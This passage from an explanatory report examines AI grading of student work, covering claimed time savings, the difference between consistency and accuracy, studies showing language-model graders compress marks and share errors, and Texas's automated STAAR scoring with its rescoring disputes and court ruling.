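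A model can be slower than a person. Zhao and colleagues also tried a smaller model on a rented graphics processor, to test what researchers could run themselves to keep their data private. The model took about 38 hours to annotate the 64 sample transcripts, or nearly 36 minutes each, and agreed with people less often than the larger models did.

In the Mandarin study, checking took about 30% as long as grading from scratch. The Brussels mathematics graders also checked every answer but saved only about 23% of their time, so checking must have taken about 77% as long as ordinary grading. Reviewing fewer answers can save as much time as checking each one faster. Texas has people regrade 28.2% of answers from scratch, which leaves about as much human work per answer, on average, as the Mandarin checks did.

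### A 96% cut in evaluation time

Estimates of much larger savings usually assume that nobody checks the AI grader. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries that language models wrote from patients' records. These summaries can save doctors reading time, but somebody has to judge whether they are accurate and complete. Doctors took about 10 minutes to score each one on nine qualities. OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary, which the researchers report as a 96% reduction in time.

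The 96% figure compares a computer's processing time with a doctor's working time, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many hours its doctors will get back. If no doctor checks the scores, doctors save 100% of their grading time, because nobody works during those 22 seconds. If a doctor checks every score and each check takes three minutes, the saving is 70%.

The model's scores were good enough to make full replacement worth considering. Croxford and colleagues compared the median of seven model runs with the median of seven doctors' scores on 40 summaries and found agreement of 0.818, where 1 is perfect. They also replaced one of the seven doctors with the model and found no significant change in how well the panel agreed. A hospital that replaced only one doctor would save 10 of the panel's 70 minutes per summary, or 14%.

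Other research also points to savings well below 96% when people remain involved. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites the clinical figure alongside a 2025 study by Ahmed and colleagues on labelling work in software engineering. That study found that models could replace 9% to 33% of the human effort without significantly changing how well the annotators agreed, which would leave people at least two-thirds of the work. Even these savings required using the model's confidence to decide which items it would label.

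### Markly and the cost of approving every comment

If a person has to approve feedback before students see it, they wait until that person is free, however quickly the model produced it. Checking a sample after releasing the grades avoids this delay, but some students will receive wrong grades before the check.

In Singapore, teachers review AI-drafted feedback, and edit or reject it where needed, before students see it. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes Markly, an Education Ministry tool that drafts feedback on students' writing. Geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can now use it, and some secondary schools are trying it for English, history and social studies. The ministry has set a similar rule for Chinese Language teachers, who could use AI to mark essays from September 2026, according to *Chinese Language teachers in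 secondary schools to use AI for marking essays* (Yap, 2026).

Nobody has yet measured how much time Markly saves. The ministry is still collecting feedback from schools and will assess the pilot before deciding how to use the tool more widely. The best available figure is an estimate from Ghazali Abdul Wahab, who teaches English at Canberra Secondary School. He told Tushara that marking six drafts from each student would take practically a whole term by hand, compared with three weeks using Markly. He first had to mark three to five scripts in detail so that the tool could imitate his style. He has chosen not to use its grades and marks the final version himself.

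His estimate is about how quickly students can move from one draft to the next. He may not work fewer hours, because without Markly he would probably have marked fewer drafts. If checking a draft takes a third as long as marking it, a teacher can check six drafts in the time it takes to mark two by hand, so students get three times as much feedback for the same hours of work. Something similar may have happened in Brazil, where students wrote more essays and teachers' correcting hours did not measurably fall.

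### Lower workload, same hours

YouGov surveyed 1,033 teachers in Britain about AI in June 2026 for Bett, an educational technology trade show. Half said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had cut their hours, according to Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*. One in ten said it had increased their workload.

Among teachers who use AI, 51% reported a lower workload and 35% worked fewer hours, while 55% worked the same hours and 4% worked more (Illingworth, 2026, *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It*). TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* reports that other work is taking up the time that AI frees.

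The survey covers every use of AI, including planning lessons and preparing materials, so it can't show how much time AI grading saves. It also relies on teachers' own impressions. Bett has a commercial interest in educational technology, so its modest figure for hours saved is more credible than a large one would be.

The government's annual survey in England doesn't show a general fall in hours either. Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports in *Teacher and leader workload rates remain high* that teachers still work nearly 50 hours a week. Workload was stable in 2026, although Illingworth notes that the share of teachers who regularly use AI had doubled in a year, to about 80%. Without AI, hours might have risen, and many teachers probably use it only for small tasks.

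Saved time can be valuable even if the working week stays the same length. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 59% of US school educators used AI tools last year, and that 64% of those users said the tools freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. Students may benefit if teachers spend that time with them.

Reducing marking time doesn't lower the wage bill of a school that pays its teachers a salary, and the school also has to pay for the AI grader. Letrus, by contrast, paid its graders by the essay, so it saved $0.85 each time the software replaced one of their grades.

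## Why a consistent grader can still be a biased one

The third premise in the case for replacement is that AI grades are at least as consistent as human ones. A grader can give the same wrong grade every time, yet people often take consistency as evidence for the fourth premise, that the grades are accurate enough to use.

A grader's consistency can mean its repeatability, which is how closely its marks match when it grades the same work again, or its agreement with another grader, which is how closely their marks match on the same work. Both differ from accuracy, which is how close a grade comes to the one the work deserves. Anyone can measure an AI grader's repeatability by running it twice on the same work. Accuracy is much harder to measure because nobody can look up the mark an essay deserves, so researchers usually estimate it from agreement with reference grades given by trusted humans.

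Christodoulou and Wheadon, whose company No More Marking uses AI judges to assess writing, make a related distinction between reliability and validity in *The black box of AI assessment* (2026). A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result measures what it should. In their example, markers would all agree on the scores for a ten-word spelling test, but those scores would be a poor measure of how well a student writes.

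### Two measures of agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement:

exact agreement = pieces given the same score by both graders / all pieces

It treats a near miss and a wild error alike, and it gives credit for matches that would happen by chance. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) addresses both problems:

QWK = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)² *O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)² *E*ᵢⱼ

*O*ᵢⱼ is the number of pieces that received score *i* from one grader and *j* from the other. *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected if someone shuffled the second grader's scores at random. Squaring the gap between scores makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

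Suppose a trusted grader scores 20 essays from 1 to 3, and then a second person and an AI grader score the same essays:

| Reference score | Essays | Second person gives 1 / 2 / 3 | AI gives 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 / 2 / 0 | 1 / 4 / 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 / 6 / 2 | 0 / 10 / 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 4 / 1 |

The second person and the AI each match the reference on 12 of the 20 essays, so exact agreement is 60% for both. Each misses by one point on the other eight, so their squared gaps add up to 8. Their QWK differs because it compares that total with the total expected if the grader's scores were shuffled among the essays. For the second person, the expected total is 20, so QWK is 1 − 8/20 = 0.60. The AI gave 18 of the 20 essays a 2, so even its shuffled scores would rarely be far from the reference. Its expected total is only 12, so its QWK is 1 − 8/12 = 0.33.

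The AI's average score matches the reference average of 2, so comparing averages would not show that the AI failed to identify four of the five best essays and four of the five worst. Researchers call this pattern compression and have repeatedly found it in language-model graders.

### Bias and random error

A grader's errors have a random part, which changes from one script to the next, and a bias, which repeats. Their sizes combine as follows:

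mean squared error = bias² + variance of the random part

The square root of the mean squared error gives a typical error in marks. Take a human grader with no bias and a random error of 1.0 mark (its standard deviation), and an AI grader with a random error of only 0.3 but a bias of 0.5:

| | Human grader | AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on one script | 1.0 | √(0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.58 |
| Typical error in the average of 30 scripts | 1.0/√30 = 0.18 | √(0.5² + 0.3²/30) = 0.50 |

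The AI grader is closer to the right mark on a single script, but its average over 30 scripts is almost three times as far off as the human average, because averaging reduces random errors but not bias. With these numbers, the human average is closer for four or more scripts.

The 30 scripts could be a class whose average a school wants to compare with last year's, or one student's essays over a degree. When many people share the grading, one marker's preference for long words affects only the students that marker grades. If a model with the same preference grades everyone, it affects every student, and those who write plainly are at a disadvantage in every course.

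The harm a bias does depends on how the institution uses the grades. If the AI adds half a mark to every script, the ranking stays the same, and a prize for the top ten essays goes to the same ten students. But if there is a pass mark, everyone who deserved to fail by less than half a mark passes. Random human errors would push some borderline students up and others down, but the uniform bias moves them all up and raises the pass rate.

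Few real biases shift every score by the same amount. If an AI grader rewards length, it also changes how students rank. A grader that pulls scores toward the middle can leave the ranking intact, but it moves strong students below the boundary for a top grade and weak ones above the boundary for a pass.

### Psychology essays at three universities

Current models can give the same essay the same mark almost every time and still disagree with human markers much of the time. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a Cambridge-led research project, tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on psychology essays. When the models re-marked 100 essays over five days, Gemini's marks were identical 99% of the time, Claude's 98% and GPT-5.4's 84%.

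Agreement with human markers was far lower. The next table compares the three models' combined marks with the official marks. The essay counts come from the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. "Same class" means that both marks fall in the same one of five degree classes, from First to Fail.

| University | Essays | Same class | Average gap, out of 100 | QWK |
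|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

Every model's marks were less spread out than the human marks, with between 47% and 82% of the human spread, depending on the model and university. On average, an essay that people marked at 75 received several points less from the models, and one marked at 50 received several points more. The team had tried various prompts to prevent this compression, including some that told the models what distribution of marks to expect, but it occurred even with the best prompts.

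The AI marks also rose slightly with an essay's length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity, while the human marks hardly did. These effects are small on any one essay, but averaging a student's marks across essays doesn't remove them, because students tend to write in a similar style from one essay to the next.

The Cambridge result is better than it looks, because two human essay markers often agree only moderately. OpRaise judged its QWK of 0.61 close to what two people would achieve, but the results at the other two universities fell short of that. The researchers suspect the range of grades explains the difference, since it was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. The Cambridge essays also came from supervised exams, while the Manchester Metropolitan ones were coursework. Either way, a university can't assume that accuracy measured elsewhere will hold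 for its own essays.

### The finding that AI marks higher

In August 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reported that AI tools typically award higher marks than people. The article was based on *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026), in which Kay, Rutherford and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria.

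Each model marked the essays under four conditions: with the rubric alone, with the rubric and the essays given one after another in a single chat, with human marks added, and with human marks and feedback added. The human average was 66.1 out of 100. Seven of the eight combinations of model and condition produced a higher average, although one of those seven differences was not statistically significant.

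The exception makes the main finding less general. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.6 points below the human markers with the rubric alone, and 7.3 points above them when it marked the essays in sequence in one chat. That change in setup raised its average for the same essays by almost 11 points.

By contrast, marks changed little when the models repeated the marking with the same set-up. When each model marked 15 of the essays five times using only the rubric, the typical standard deviation of an essay's overall mark was about 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 2 for GPT-5.1.

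The AI's marks for individual essays differed from the human marks by more than the averages suggest. Its overall marks ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above it. Kay and colleagues estimated that the AI would give a weak essay, with a human mark of 50, about 16 points more, and an excellent one, with a human mark of 80, about 13 points less. The two essays would then get nearly the same mark, roughly 66 and 67.

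Part of that gap would probably appear with a second human marker too. Only one academic marked each essay, and a mark as high as 80 is more likely than most to include some luck. If two people's marks correlated at 0.6, a second person would give an average of about 74 to essays that the first had marked at 80, which would account for about two-fifths of the AI's 13-point gap. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that single human marks are unreliable and suggest comparing AI with a consensus of markers instead.

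### School essays and learners' essays

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, had a second human marker for most of their essays. They tested three GPT and three Llama models on 3,352 essays by students in grades 7 to 10 and 1,917 by university students learning English. They gave the models a rubric but no further training.

On the school essays, the two human raters had a QWK of 0.72 with each other, while no model exceeded 0.30 with either of them. The best model result on the learners' essays was 0.34, but only one person had scored each of those, so there is no figure for agreement between humans to compare it with.

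The models' errors again formed a pattern. They gave relatively high scores to short, undeveloped essays that addressed the question, and relatively low scores to well-developed essays with small spelling or punctuation mistakes. An automatic checker found at least one such mistake in every essay with the top human score. The models' comments had more praise for essays they scored higher, so a teacher reading them would find a coherent explanation for a score that human raters would not have given.

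Some models were better at ranking essays than at giving them the right marks. On one set of school essays, Llama 3's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the first human rater's, but a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of only 0.30. Shifting or compressing all the marks uniformly lowers QWK but doesn't affect correlation. Llama 3's errors would therefore matter less in a ranking than in an exam with fixed grade boundaries.

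These were mostly older or smaller models, and the newest GPT model in the study was GPT-5 mini. But newer models were not reliably closer to the human scores. Llama 4 did worse than Llama 3 on the school essays and better on the learners' essays. Adding two scored examples to the prompt helped modestly, and only in some cases.

### Lenient ratings at work

Managers' ratings of their staff are known to cluster in the middle of the scale and rarely include the lowest grades. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested whether a language model would avoid these faults. They asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1 to 5.

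Nobody knows the correct rating for each chief executive. But Rilke and Sliwka also used a scale on which 1 meant the worst fifth of the group and 5 the best fifth, so about 20% of the ratings should have been 1s. Only 0.2% of the model's ratings were 1s. Correct ratings would have averaged 3, but the model's averaged 3.57.

Rating three or five people in one request spread the ratings out more but did not make the model stricter. The share of 1s reached only 0.8% with groups of five, and the average rose to about 3.7. The method worked better on job applications that the researchers had generated at set levels of quality. When the model rated five of these at once, with instructions about the distribution, its ratings came close to the target.

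Comparing several pieces in one request is different from marking them one after another in a long chat, which produced the narrowest spread of marks in the bioscience study. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show which method an essay marker should use, but they suggest testing the format of the request as carefully as the choice of model.

### Where AI graders came close to people

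The results are better for short answers with explicit criteria, such as those in the Brussels mathematics tests. Two graders independently marked the same 30 answers to a question, and Vanhoyweghen and colleagues counted the model as passing if it differed from a person by no more than people differed from each other. The model agreed with people about as closely as they agreed with each other, and sometimes more closely.

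This is a fairer test than requiring a perfect match, but a biased grader can pass it. In the 30-script example, two unbiased people with random errors of 1.0 would typically differ by √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 marks, while a person and the biased AI grader would differ by only √(1² + 0.5² + 0.3²) = 1.16. The AI would appear to agree with people more closely than they agree with each other, despite marking half a point too high on average. The Brussels comparison also favoured the model because people saw its scores while grading.

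The team biased the grades upward by taking the highest of the model's five scores as the provisional grade, to protect students from being marked too low. If five scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest is about 0.35 above their average. The model also tended to look for an expression resembling the right answer and give full credit for an incomplete solution. Running the model five times can't expose this mistake if the model makes it every time, which may be one reason the spread between scores did not identify the bad grades.

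*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in a bioinformatics course with 119 students in Ljubljana. The course had 36 written questions, and the researchers randomly assigned each answer to a model or a teaching assistant. Students didn't know which had graded their answers. On 670 answers that teaching assistants had graded, five of the models agreed with the assistants 85% to 90% of the time on whether an answer met a criterion. The smallest model agreed 75% of the time.

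These figures are encouraging, but agreement was fairly easy to reach in this course. The average score was about 83%, so a grader could often be right just by giving credit. Accuracy fell on the harder questions. The researchers had also refined the rubrics using the same 670 answers, by checking where GPT-4o disagreed with the teaching assistants, so the models might do slightly worse on new answers.

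A repeatable grader can also be accurate. The University of Zurich's *Quantitative Analysis* ran five models three times on each grading task from finance and political science exams. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the most repeatable models and came closest to the human grades. GPT-4o varied more on the political science answers and tended to give weak answers too many points. Averaging its three runs made its grades steadier but can't correct overscoring that occurs in every run.

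### Why a panel of models corrects so little

If one human grader might be biased, an exam board can ask several and average their marks. An institution could do the same with several AI models. The benefit depends on whether they make different mistakes. For *k* graders whose random errors are equally large and have a correlation of *ρ* with each other:

variance of the average = variance of one grader × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*)

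Averaging the scores of three graders reduces the typical error by 42% if the correlation between their errors (*ρ*) is 0, but by only 7% if *ρ* is 0.8. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all three share.

AI graders seem to share many of their errors. On the psychology essays, every pair of models agreed with a QWK above 0.74, higher than their agreement with human markers at any of the three universities. Combining the models did not remove the compression.

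In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this by comparing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The graders made 5,003 judgements about material that already had human ratings, including chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies.

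Even among AI graders, the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, depending on the model and whether it judged one criterion or a whole rubric at a time. Jev made the full set of judgements for about six cents. In most comparisons, neither decision model was significantly less accurate than the language model.

A grader this cheap would be a good second opinion if it made different mistakes from other graders. To test this, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 wrong answers that Jev had been most confident about on multi-level scales. The three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50.3% that the researchers estimated for independent errors. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

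Some of these "errors" may be reasonable judgements, since most of Jev's occurred where the human raters had disagreed. But this can't explain the shared errors on items where the raters were unanimous. No panel that took the median of the AI verdicts was significantly more accurate than its best single member, and the more expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors.

The shared errors can also work against the people graded. On the learners' essays, 36.3% of the human ratings were in the top two levels of the scale, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and each of the three language models. An institution therefore can't correct for the errors by assuming that AI graders are lenient and lowering every mark.

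Agreement among AI graders is weak evidence that a grade is right, especially if they are all confident. A human second reader is less likely than another model to repeat the first model's mistakes, and so can catch errors the other model would miss. OpRaise suggests reversing the roles, with AI marking alongside a person and a review when their grades differ widely.

### Human graders also disagree, tire and drift

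Defenders of AI grading reply that human graders don't meet the standard used in these studies, since people tire and differ from one another. Mathew and colleagues add that even with a clear rubric, one person's marks can drift over time or reflect prior expectations.

People also have biases, and the example with the 30 scripts makes their average marks look too accurate because it treats all human error as random. Suppose that half the variance in human marks comes from some graders being stricter than others. The typical error on one script is still 1.0. But if one person marks all 30 scripts, the error in the average is √(0.5 + 0.5/30) = 0.72, which is worse than the AI's 0.50. Dividing the scripts among five people reduces it to √(0.5/5 + 0.5/30) = 0.34. Human grading has the advantage when several people share the work, so a small course with one lecturer may not have it.

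Rilke and Sliwka provide the best evidence that a model can be less biased than people. In an earlier experiment, human raters had judged online workers from noisy but objective information about their performance, and were lenient when they knew a bonus depended on the rating. Given the same information, GPT-5-mini was far more accurate and showed no sign of leniency, whether or not the prompt mentioned the bonus. Its ratings came close to the best estimate possible from that information. The same model had been lenient when rating chief executives, where it had no objective standard.

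Unlike random error, a stable bias can be corrected. In the example, subtracting the known half mark from every script would reduce the AI's typical error to 0.3 on one script and 0.05 on the average of 30, much better than the human grader on both. The institution needs enough reference grades to measure the bias, and the bias has to stay the same.

A grader that compresses marks into a narrow range is harder to correct than one that marks every essay too high or too low by the same amount. In the bioscience study, human marks of 50 and 80 corresponded to AI marks of about 66 and 67. Stretching that one-point difference back to 30 points would magnify the model's random errors about thirtyfold. The correction would also depend on how the essays were presented, because GPT-5.1's average mark moved by almost 11 points between two ways of presenting the same essays.

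## What wrong grades cost: state tests in Texas and Massachusetts

The fourth premise in the case for replacement is that AI grades are accurate enough for how they are used. State test grades can be used to decide which students take remedial classes and which schools stay open. Texas uses its tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), to rate every public school and district from A to F. The Texas Tribune reported in 2024 that if a school fails five years in a row, the education commissioner must close it or replace the elected school board with appointed managers.

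Students have less at stake. Even the lowest result can't hold a student back, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026), but many high school students rely on their STAAR scores to meet a graduation requirement.

### Why Texas needed so much more scoring

Starting in the 2022–23 school year, Texas law limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points on a test. The redesigned tests have an essay in every grade and short written answers in several subjects, with six to seven times as many written questions as before. Students wrote about 15.8 million answers in 2024, according to *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), a Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruling in a lawsuit over school ratings. The state has 21 days after a test to grade the answers and report the results.

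A computer can mark multiple-choice answers for almost nothing, but written answers have to be read, so the redesign created most of the work that the scoring engine took over. The commissioner, Mike Morath, told legislators that the state would have to use automated scoring unless they provided more money.

### The forecast saving and the reported one

In 2024 the Texas Education Agency expected the engine to save $15 million to $20 million a year. In 2026 it told The Austin Chronicle that the net saving from 2023 to 2024 had been about $9.8 million, which is 49% to 65% of the forecast.

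The two figures may have different baselines. The later one compares spring 2023, when people scored the redesigned test, with spring 2024, when the engine did most of the scoring. The forecast compares the engine with the hypothetical cost of using only human scorers, which sources describe differently. The court opinion calls the $15 million to $20 million an additional cost, while the San Antonio Report gives it as the cost of keeping full human scoring.

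If "additional" means on top of what Texas spent before the redesign, the engine could not have saved the whole amount, because people still score more than a quarter of the answers. The forecast may also cover only scorers' pay, while a "net" saving should subtract the cost of the engine. Neither figure came with a breakdown, so the gap could mean either that the engine saved less than the agency expected or that the agency measured something different.

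The reported saving of $9.8 million is the better figure for a cost comparison. It comes to about 62 cents per written answer, or roughly $3 for each of the three million tests. The state's testing contracts for 2021 to 2024 totaled $388 million, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas hires two companies to run STAAR, moving toward statewide online testing*, so the saving is about a tenth of one year's share.

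The agency has also given two different counts of its scorers. An official told The Texas Tribune in 2024 that it had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. In the later account, the number fell by almost 10,000 from about 15,000. One count may cover only the spring tests, or one may count people and the other the jobs they took. Both show a cut of about two-thirds, close to what one would expect when people score 28% of the answers.

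### What happens to a Texas student's answer

Scoring begins with an engine that the contractor, Cambium, has fitted to answers from earlier trials of the same question, about 3,000 of them in the original system. In spring 2024 an answer then went through these steps:

1. The software checked for answers that could earn no points. It gave a zero to blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mostly in Spanish on an English test, and text that mainly repeated itself. It did the same to essays of fewer than nine words and essays that were at least 80% copied from the test. No person reviewed these zeros.
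2. The engine scored everything else.
3. People scored a random sample of about 10%, without seeing the engine's scores. Staff compared the two sets every day.
4. Expert scorers took the unusual answers, such as those with many words that the engine had not met before.
5. Other scorers took the answers on which the engine's confidence fell in the lowest tenth.
6. Cambium refitted the engine to the new human scores and ran every answer through it again. People then scored any further answers that the new version marked as unusual or low in confidence.

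Whenever a person scored an answer, that score was final. Tests in Spanish went entirely to people.

The refitting in step 6 was supposed to happen during the test window but happened a few days after testing closed. The Texas Education Agency wants human scores back sooner so that the engine can be refitted earlier. Refitting bases the engine's scoring on this year's answers instead of an old trial, but its standard can change as a result, and the final scores come from a version that did not exist when students took the test.

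Using two versions of the engine also increases the human work. Each version flags about a tenth of answers as low-confidence, but they flag partly different answers. Together they sent 16.4% of all answers to people, more than the random sample and the unusual answers combined.

### How closely the engine matched people

The spring 2024 reading tests produced 9.69 million of the year's written answers, and people scored 28.2% of them. The random sample gives the fairest picture of the engine's accuracy, because nobody chose those answers for being easy or hard. Texas also had second readers score some answers, which shows how often two people agree:

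| Short answers | Two people gave the same score | Engine and people gave the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% |

On the random sample, the engine matched people slightly more often than people matched each other. But Cambium had used more than a quarter of these answers to refit and test the engine, which weakens the comparison. On answers kept out of the fitting, agreement was 87.8%, but two people had already agreed on most of those answers, so they were probably easier. The two tests give almost the same result.

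One tenth-grade question was an exception. Two human graders gave the same score 84.1% of the time, while the engine matched a human grader 79.5% of the time. The question still passed because the agency's rule allows the engine's rate to be up to 5.25 percentage points below the rate for two human graders.

Low-confidence answers were harder for both human graders and the engine to grade, but much more so for the engine. This is good evidence that the confidence ranking finds answers that need a human grader, but it doesn't show that the engine can safely grade all the others.

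Essays are harder to score consistently. A student can earn up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions, such as spelling and grammar. On ideas, the engine and human graders gave the same score on 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade, and differed by at least two points on about one essay in ten. Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large differences more heavily, was between 0.86 and 0.92, above the agency's minimum of 0.70. An engine can therefore meet the agency's minimum and still give tens of thousands of students an essay score at least two points away from the one a person would give.

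The engine's accuracy hardly varied between groups of students. On the score for ideas, exact agreement with human graders ranged from 51% for white students to 57% for emergent bilingual students, Texas's term for those still learning English. In every group, the average engine score was within 0.05 standard deviations of the average human score. On one short question, the engine's scoring fell below the agency's standard for boys and for emergent bilingual students.

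These group comparisons measure agreement with human scorers, so they can't reveal a bias that the scorers and the engine share. They also leave out the answers that received automatic zeros. Some of the rules that trigger those zeros, such as the one on Spanish, could affect emergent bilingual students more than other students.

### The rise in zeros

Texas first used the engine in December 2023, on a limited scale, and the share of written answers scoring zero rose across the state. Lori Rapp, the superintendent of Lewisville's school district, told The Texas Tribune that the district's zeros had increased drastically and that she couldn't tell whether the question or the engine was the cause.

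The agency blamed other changes. In December 2022 only a blank answer could receive a zero, but under the new rubric an answer without a coherent structure or evidence receives one too. An essay that scores zero for ideas must also score zero for conventions, so a student can now write correct sentences and receive 0 out of 10. In addition, most students who take the test in December are retaking it after a low score, although Lewisville's students were taking it for the first time.

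The rubric and the scorer both changed between December 2022 and December 2023, so comparing those two dates can't separate their effects. Comparing spring 2023 with spring 2024 would be better, because both tests used the new design but people scored the first and the engine scored most of the second. Even then, a change in students' writing could be mistaken for a change in scoring.

The spring 2024 results are evidence against the idea that the engine simply graded more harshly than people. Its average scores were close to human ones on every question, and on one third-grade question its average was noticeably higher, at 0.91 points compared with 0.81.

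About 10% of essays in spring 2024 received an automatic zero, mostly for being too short or copied. In third grade, the share was nearly 16%. Most of these zeros were probably correct, since an eight-word essay can hardly develop an idea. But a faulty rule would produce many wrong zeros, and no person would see them unless somebody asked.

In March 2024 the Texas Education Agency offered to let districts look at their December essays that had scored zero. According to the agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), officials would not discuss the scoring or take rescoring requests at these appointments. The agency wanted to keep the questions secret so that it could reuse them.

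### What the rescored tests show

Parents and districts can ask for a person to rescore a test. The agency charges $50 but waives the fee if the score rises, and it never lowers a score. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025) reported that the district submitted 5,420 tests in 2025 and 35% received higher scores. The year before, about 43% of more than 4,600 answers gained points. Statewide, schools had submitted about 21,600 of more than three million reading tests by late July 2025, and nearly 6,200 scores had changed.

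Dallas superintendent Stephanie Elizalde said the results affected trust in the system. In a reply to another district, an agency official said districts usually submit only tests with a reasonable chance of gaining points. The fee gives them a reason to choose carefully, so the share of submitted tests whose scores rise can't be applied to all tests.

Selection may not be needed to explain the statewide figure. In spring 2024 the engine and people gave different scores for ideas on about 46% of essays. Some of those were low-confidence essays that people scored anyway, and without them the share would be about 43%. Since the average scores were nearly equal, a person would raise roughly half of those scores and lower the other half. A person would therefore have given a higher score for ideas to more than a fifth of the engine-scored essays if a district had picked them at random.

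The rule against lowering scores hides the cases where the engine marked a student too high, so every visible change looks like a score that was too low. A statewide rate of 28%, compared with a fifth, is weak evidence that the engine is worse than a human scorer. It is better evidence that one reading of an essay, by a person or an engine, is an uncertain basis for a decision about a student.

Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests, and scores rose on 85%, nearly 40% of them by four or more points out of 10. Scores also rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted statewide. Ordinary disagreement wouldn't produce so many large changes, although districts might have picked out essays with implausible zeros. A faulty automatic rule could also explain the changes. Nobody has shown that there was one, but third grade had the largest share of automatic zeros the year before.

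The agency could test whether the engine is at fault by comparing how often scores rose on resubmitted tests first scored by people and on those first scored by the engine. If the human-scored tests rose just as often, the problem would lie in essay scoring generally. The official wrote that districts had requested rescoring for both kinds, but the reply quoted in The Dallas Morning News gives no separate rates.

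### The July 2025 ruling

Five Texas districts sued in August 2024 to stop the state from publishing that year's school ratings, and 28 more joined them. They argued, among other things, that the scoring engine had made the tests unreliable. A trial court blocked the ratings, but on July 3, 2025, the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed that decision and dismissed the claims.

The state had called testing experts, including Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who sits on the committee that advises Texas on its tests. He testified that the engine does better than a second human reader would, which is consistent with the agency's figures for short answers in spring 2024. He attributed the lower results to a real decline in achievement. The districts relied on school administrators who described surprising scores, and the court held that only expert evidence could show that the scoring was unreliable.

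The districts also pointed to the tests whose scores rose after rescoring. The court answered that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not which was right. This is a fair objection to treating every raised score as a proven engine error. But Texas treats the human score as final whenever the two differ, so by the state's own rules, a student whose score was raised had first received the wrong one.

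One of the three judges on the Fifteenth Court of Appeals dissented in part. The judge agreed that the trial court should not have blocked the ratings, but objected to dismissing the complaint about the engine for lack of expert evidence. The districts had repeatedly asked for access to the state's records, which an expert would need, but never received it.

The court ruled that the commissioner had acted within the law. It did not decide whether people or machines should grade the tests, so the ruling is weaker support for the engine than it might seem. The agency's own measurements are better evidence of accuracy.

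### Two sets of corrected school ratings

Rescoring can also change a school's rating. Arlington's school district requested 4,370 rescores in 2025, and 935 students' scores rose. The district says that, as a result, 616 students moved up a performance level and 39 met graduation criteria. But the agency did not process the new scores in time for the ratings it published in August, so the district appealed.

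The appeal succeeded in December 2025. Six schools went up a letter grade, including Berry Elementary, which rose from an F to a D (Arlington ISD, 2025). The district's overall score rose only one point, to 77. Superintendent Matt Smith said many of the students had been in a marginal range, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. The district said only AI had scored the writing in question.

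The first ratings were wrong because the original scores were too low under the state's rules and because the agency left out the corrections. Only the low scores had anything to do with the engine.

Reports of what Arlington paid range from $170,000 to over $200,000, and waived fees could explain the difference. At $50 each, 4,370 requests cost $218,500. If the agency waived the fee for the 935 that led to a higher score, the final bill was $171,750, or about $184 for each student whose score rose. The district requested rescoring again in 2026, and 22% of 3,268 answers came back higher, according to a post by Arlington ISD.

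In September 2026, the agency made a second set of corrections, unrelated to the engine. It gave extra credit to about 27,200 students for "text entry" answers, in which students type a number, a word or a phrase. A computer marks these by fixed rules, which staff had decided were too strict. An agency spokesperson gave The Texas Tribune the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". Five districts and nine schools received higher ratings.

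In 2026 the agency reviewed more than 1.6 million tests itself, and every student whose answer qualified received the credit. In 2025, by contrast, a student with a wrong essay score got it corrected only if a parent or district asked and risked having to pay.

### How Massachusetts misgraded 1,400 essays

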